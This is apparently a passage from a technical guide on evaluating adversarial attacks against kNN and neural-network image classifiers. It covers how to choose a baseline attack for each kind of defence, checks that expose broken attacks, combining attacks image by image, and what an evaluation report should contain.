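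For each network, Cinà and colleagues plotted accuracy against the size of the permitted change. They used the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each size as a reference curve, and scored each attack by how close it came. An attack that matches the reference everywhere scores 100 per cent. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 per cent as implemented in the software library AdvLib, and 26 per cent as implemented in another library, ART. They trace such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of restarts.

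Two papers could therefore both report APGD results and disagree completely about the same model. The larger study behind these figures, *AttackBench* (2024), covers more than 800 configurations and finds that only a few attacks beat the rest. Implementation errors kept many of the others from finding better solutions or from running at all.

The formulas printed in Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 paper appear to contain slips, so someone who implemented the attack from the paper alone could easily end up with a weaker one. A standard should therefore be a maintained program with a version number and a set of test cases. For 1-NN, the tests can use exact distances to the nearest adversarial example, whereas the reference curve in the neural-network tests shows only the best result from the included attacks.

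### Has any kNN attack become a standard?

Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues compared GeoAdEx with the 2020 attack and also used that attack to start their search, though Sitawarin was also an author of the 2020 paper. In the same tests, they compared GeoAdEx with Yang and colleagues' attack, whose public code Sitawarin and Wagner had already run in 2020.

Other papers made a different choice, including those on ASK, DAEkNN and the DistanceProbe. One practical reason may be that all three limited the largest change to any pixel, while the 2020 attack minimises the l2 norm, so they would have had to adapt the attack to use it.

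The main benchmarks for neural networks do not provide a standard kNN attack. The attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* all follow a model's gradients, and the paper acknowledges that they do not faithfully evaluate defences with non-differentiable parts. This limitation applies to a plain kNN vote, which is non-differentiable.

These few papers are too small a sample to show how widely the 2020 attack is used. I have not checked how many other papers use it, whether its code still runs on current software, or whether common attack libraries such as Foolbox, CleverHans and ART include it.

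## How should a baseline attack be chosen and reported for a given defence?

Until the field adopts a standard kNN attack, evaluators have to choose one for each defence. The choice depends mainly on where the defence searches for neighbours when it classifies an input.

| Search at test time | Main attack | Lower bound on the minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN on raw inputs | Exact method | Not needed |
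| kNN on raw inputs, small k | GeoAdEx, started from the gradient attack's result | Border-based bound |
| kNN on raw inputs, large k | Gradient attack with several starts | Border-based bound, often loose |
| kNN on network features | Gradient attack with several starts, adapted to every layer and rule in use | Rarely available |
| No search | Standard network attack, such as AutoAttack | Network verification, where feasible |

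### Where the search takes place

For 1-NN on raw inputs, the exact method of Wang and colleagues uses quadratic programs for l2 changes and linear programs for l∞ or l1 changes. If the designers pruned the training set, the evaluator should run the method on the remaining points, since the removed ones no longer affect the label.

The exact method still works if a linear step, such as PCA, comes before the search. With A for the matrix of that step, the attacker needs

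‖A(x + δ) − Ax_j‖² ≤ ‖A(x + δ) − Ax_i‖².

The squared length of A(x + δ) cancels as before, so the constraint is linear in δ. The evaluator can therefore find the smallest change to the original pixels instead of the smallest change to the PCA components. These changes can differ greatly in the l∞ norm because one component may combine hundreds of pixels.

No sharp limit defines a small k. Sitawarin and colleagues tested GeoAdEx with k up to 7 on data with at most 54 features. On a larger problem, an evaluator could try it on 20 images first. If it rarely improves on its starting distance within the time limit, the remaining time is better used for more starts of the gradient attack. The lower bound must then come from Wang and colleagues' formula, since the fast version of GeoAdEx gives none. They explain the formula for two classes, but it also holds for more, because the correct class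 can't lose while it has a majority of the k votes. When k is odd, the attacker therefore needs at least (k + 1)/2 neighbours from other classes.

For kNN on network features, a second attack that needs little compute is to alter images to fool the underlying network, then pass them to the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with altered images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, because these are more likely to fool another model. AutoAttack needs an adjustment for this use because it returns the original image when it fails to fool the network, which would leave the defence untested on that image.

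A defence may also use neighbours only during training. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) describes NNPRAT, a form of adversarial training that searches for neighbours within each batch of 128 training images. For each image, NNPRAT finds the image of another class with the most similar network outputs. It then rescales the first image's outputs by an amount that depends on this neighbour and computes the training loss from the rescaled outputs.

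NNPRAT appears to need no search at test time, because the algorithm returns an ordinary network and the search relies on each image's true label, which a deployed model doesn't have. A kNN attack would therefore have no stored points to target. An evaluator who is unsure about a similar defence can delete the training data and check whether the model still classifies images. If it does, a standard network attack is the right choice.

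Singh and colleagues used standard network attacks, and their results show why 20 steps of PGD are not enough. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, NNPRAT had the highest accuracy of nine training methods under 20-step PGD, at 54.82 per cent. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 49.14 per cent and it ranked fourth.

### Matching the attack to the defence

An attack built for a slightly different classifier may fail even where adversarial examples exist. For a kNN defence, it is most important to match the distance measure, the vote, the search index, the rejection rule, the input range and the norm. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their thirteen evaluations by reading the defence's paper for reasons it might still be vulnerable. They then built a loss, chose a way to minimise it and revised both as they learned from failed attempts.

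Different distance measures can select different neighbours. Suppose the input's feature vector is (1, 0) and the stored points are A at (3, 0) and B at (1, 1). B is closer in Euclidean distance (1 against 2), but A is closer in cosine distance because it points in the same direction as the input. Sitawarin and Wagner write their loss for Deep kNN with Euclidean distance, although the model they attacked uses cosine distance. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 makes both measures select the same neighbours.

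The vote may give some neighbours more weight than others. With k = 3, suppose an altered image has one neighbour of the correct class at distance 1 and two of the wrong class at distance 3. The wrong class wins an ordinary vote by 2 to 1. If the defence divides each vote by the distance, the correct class still wins by 1 to 0.67. An attacker who stops once the wrong class has a simple majority would wrongly report success, so the attack has to check the defence's output.

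Large databases often use an approximate search index, which is fast but can miss true neighbours. The attacker may choose guide samples with an exact search, but should test every altered image on the index that the defence uses. Lower bounds can fail with an approximate index because they assume an exact search. In the toy case with a circle at 0, a triangle at 4 and the input at 1, the lower bound is 1. If the index misses the circle, the defence returns "triangle" for the unchanged input.

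Some defences also use randomness, for example by randomly shifting the image before the search. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to fix the random choice first and confirm that the attack succeeds. If it still fails, the randomness isn't the cause, and the attack itself probably needs repair. When the randomness is switched back on, the attacker averages each step over several random draws.

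If the defence can reject inputs, the attack's loss must account for the rejection rule. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluates a defence that treats adversarial examples as an extra class. In the original evaluation, the defence kept 75 per cent accuracy, partly because the attack sometimes got stuck in the rejection class. An attack with more steps and a loss that handled this class differently reduced accuracy to 3 per cent.

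The evaluator also needs to know how many clean images the defence rejects. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that a detector with 60 per cent accuracy may be very useful if it never rejects natural images, but useless if it rejects many of them. One threshold can't show this trade-off, so Carlini and colleagues ask for a ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks a detector catches against the share of clean images it rejects as the threshold varies.

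The altered input must also be valid. For images, every pixel must be within its permitted range before any rescaling by the defence. The gradient attack is meant to stop just past the border, so rounding the result to save it as an ordinary 8-bit image may move it back across. The evaluator can avoid counting such cases as successes by classifying the rounded image.

The attack should use the norm in the defence's claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims robustness to l2 changes of up to 1.5. A small l∞ change that fools it may be worth reporting, but it refutes the claim only if its l2 norm is also below 1.5. For an l∞ claim, the evaluator needs an attack such as ASK or an adapted version of Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack. If the evaluator has also run an l2 attack, it makes sense to measure the largest pixel change in each successful adversarial example,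 because any example within the l∞ limit counts against the claim.

### Checks that expose a broken attack

An attack can match the defence and still contain an error. Pintor and colleagues automated six checks for such errors and suggest an order for running them. Before running the attack, the evaluator checks on about ten images that the loss has a non-zero gradient and doesn't vary erratically when the image changes very slightly. A kNN vote always fails the gradient check. The common fix of treating a component without gradients as if it returned its input unchanged makes no sense for a vote, because a vote turns a list of features into a label. The evaluator should instead check the gradient of the attack's surrogate loss.

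The remaining checks compare the attack's results with what has to be true of any working attack:

- With no limit on the size of the change, the attack should succeed on every image. The attacker could always swap the image for a training image that the model assigns to another class, so a failure means that the search got stuck.
- Accuracy should never rise as the limit grows, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does.
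- Doubling the number of steps should barely change the results. If it improves them, the search was stopping too early.
- Extra starting points should no longer help. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can shorten the changes by 10 per cent, and that at least ten starts work well. Sitawarin and Wagner used at most four in 2020.
- The attack should return the best result of the whole run. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last image, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model.
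- An image that fools the surrogate should usually fool the defence too. Otherwise the attacker is solving the wrong problem.
- A gradient attack should succeed on almost every image that random search or a gradient-free attack can alter successfully, because it has more information.

These checks can reveal large errors. One defence that Pintor and colleagues re-tested had 48 per cent accuracy under ten steps of PGD but zero under 100 steps. Another, which compressed images before classifying them, had 74 per cent accuracy under an attack on the undefended network but about 1 per cent under an attack that accounted for the defence's own components.

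A smaller anomaly is that NNPRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 31.55 per cent under 20 steps of PGD to 32.34 per cent under 100 steps. An attack that saves its successes can't become weaker when it continues from the same starting point. The two runs may have used different settings or discarded some successes, or one of the figures may be a misprint.

For some kNN attacks, the checks need adjusting. A run that starts from a training image of another class begins with a success, so it passes the unlimited test automatically. The evaluator should separately record how often runs from the original image succeed. Convergence is easier to judge from the smallest successful distance so far than from the loss, because the loss function changes whenever the attack updates its threshold and guide samples.

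The stored training set also gives an upper limit on the distance an attack should need for each image, which is the distance to the nearest training image that the model assigns to another class. An attack that reports a larger distance has done worse than replacing the image with that training image. Carlini and colleagues report that on MNIST the median l2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9. The class-mean attack's average distance on plain kNN in 2019 was 8.6, not far below that median.

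Passing every check in the list doesn't make an attack strong. The straight-line attack on 1-NN, for example, always succeeds and converges but can still end far from the minimum. A better test is to run the attack's code on 1-NN with raw pixels, where the exact distances are known. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack gave a mean distance 11 per cent above the exact mean on two MNIST digits, so a result 50 per cent above it on the same task would suggest an error in the code. This tests the search and the choice of guides, but not the part that handles network features. To test that part, the evaluator can attack kNN on the features of an undefended network, which should be easy to fool.

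A failed check doesn't prove that the defence is weak, either. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's two APGD attacks without a size limit on six published robust networks. They found that the attacks failed on at least two of ten images for every network, and called all six evaluations unreliable. This shows that the attacks can get stuck, but not how much lower the networks' accuracy would be under a better attack with the usual size limit.

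### Combining attacks image by image

Once the attacks pass these checks, the evaluator can run several on the same images. In this invented example, the model classifies all five test images correctly before the attack. Each number is the size of the smallest successful change.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
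| 3 | Failed | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

At a radius of 1.85, attack A fools the model on images 1 and 4, and attack B fools it on images 1 and 2. Under either attack alone, the model is still right on three of the five images, a robust accuracy of 60 per cent. Together the attacks fool it on images 1, 2 and 4, so its robust accuracy is at most 40 per cent. Reporting only the lower of the two individual accuracies would give 60 per cent.

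Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image minimum, although they note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to it. Reporting the minimum avoids the conclusion that one defence is better against attack A and another against attack B, which is unhelpful because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image.

If a verification method proved that images 3 and 5 are safe up to 1.9, robust accuracy at 1.85 would be exactly 40 per cent. Without such a proof, a third attack might still lower the estimate.

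Attack A's mean distance is misleading because it leaves out image 3, on which A failed. A averages 2.0 over its four successes, close to attack B's 1.92 over all five images. On the four images where both succeeded, B averages 1.75, so A's changes are 14 per cent larger.

The mean can get worse when the attack gets better. Suppose a longer run of attack A fools the model on image 3 with a change of 4.0, and its other results stay the same. The attack now succeeds on every image, but its mean rises from 2.0 to 2.4. With failures counted as infinite, attack A's median is 2.0 both before and after the longer run. The median is 1.9 for attack B and 1.8 for the two combined.

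### What to report

A report should give the success rate next to any mean or median distance, and state which images the figures cover. For example, the mean distances from Sitawarin and Wagner's two 2020 experiments aren't directly comparable, because only their comparison of attacks on plain kNN could include images the classifier misclassified even before the attack.

The most informative single result is a curve of accuracy against the size of the permitted change. An attack that searches for the smallest change gives the whole curve in one run, once the evaluator sorts the distances. An attack with a fixed limit needs a separate run for each limit, or a binary search for each image. The curve should start at the clean accuracy and continue until accuracy reaches zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is getting stuck, which the evaluator could not see from the accuracy at a single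 radius. In the l∞ norm, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at or above that limit.

If a lower bound is available, the same graph should include a second curve showing the share of images that the lower-bound method proves safe at each perturbation size. Where the two curves are far apart, the report should give the range between them instead of quoting the attack's figure as the defence's robustness.

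The attack's running time matters because a failure after one minute is weaker evidence than a failure after an hour. Running time alone is hard to interpret, since published speed rankings of kNN attacks have reversed between machines. The number of gradient steps, starts and neighbour searches per image is easier to compare. A graph of mean distance against running time also shows whether more time would have helped.

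For the gradient attack, the settings to list include the number of guide samples, how often the attack updates them, the starting points, the step size and the range of the binary search. Carlini and colleagues also want evaluators to explain how they chose the settings. They prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-identical attacks.

Designers should release their code and trained model. Seven of the ten detection defences in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* came without code, even after a request. Carlini and colleagues report that, in a later study of defences from one conference, re-implementing them took five times as long as testing their security. For a kNN defence, the release should also include the stored points, the search index and, for Deep kNN, the calibration images. A database of 50 billion images is hard to publish,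 so the designers of such a system could release a smaller version and report how its robustness compares with that of the full system.

MNIST results alone are not enough, as Carlini and Wagner warned in 2017. Most of the evidence on kNN defences still comes from it.

An evaluation should attack the reference models as thoroughly as the defence. It should use the same images, norm and limits for both, run several tuned attacks on each, and keep the smallest change found for every image. A comparison that relies on published figures should use the lowest accuracy or distance anyone has found. For Deep kNN, for example, this is the result of the 2020 attack rather than its predecessor's.

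How designers select a model can also bias the comparison. Singh and colleagues used the version of NNPRAT from the point in training where its accuracy under 20-step PGD was highest. For two of the rival methods on CIFAR-10, the published figures come from versions chosen for the highest sum of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. NNPRAT beats both under 20-step PGD, but part of that lead may come from the selection rule. Selecting every model by the same rule, on images kept separate from the final test, would remove this advantage.
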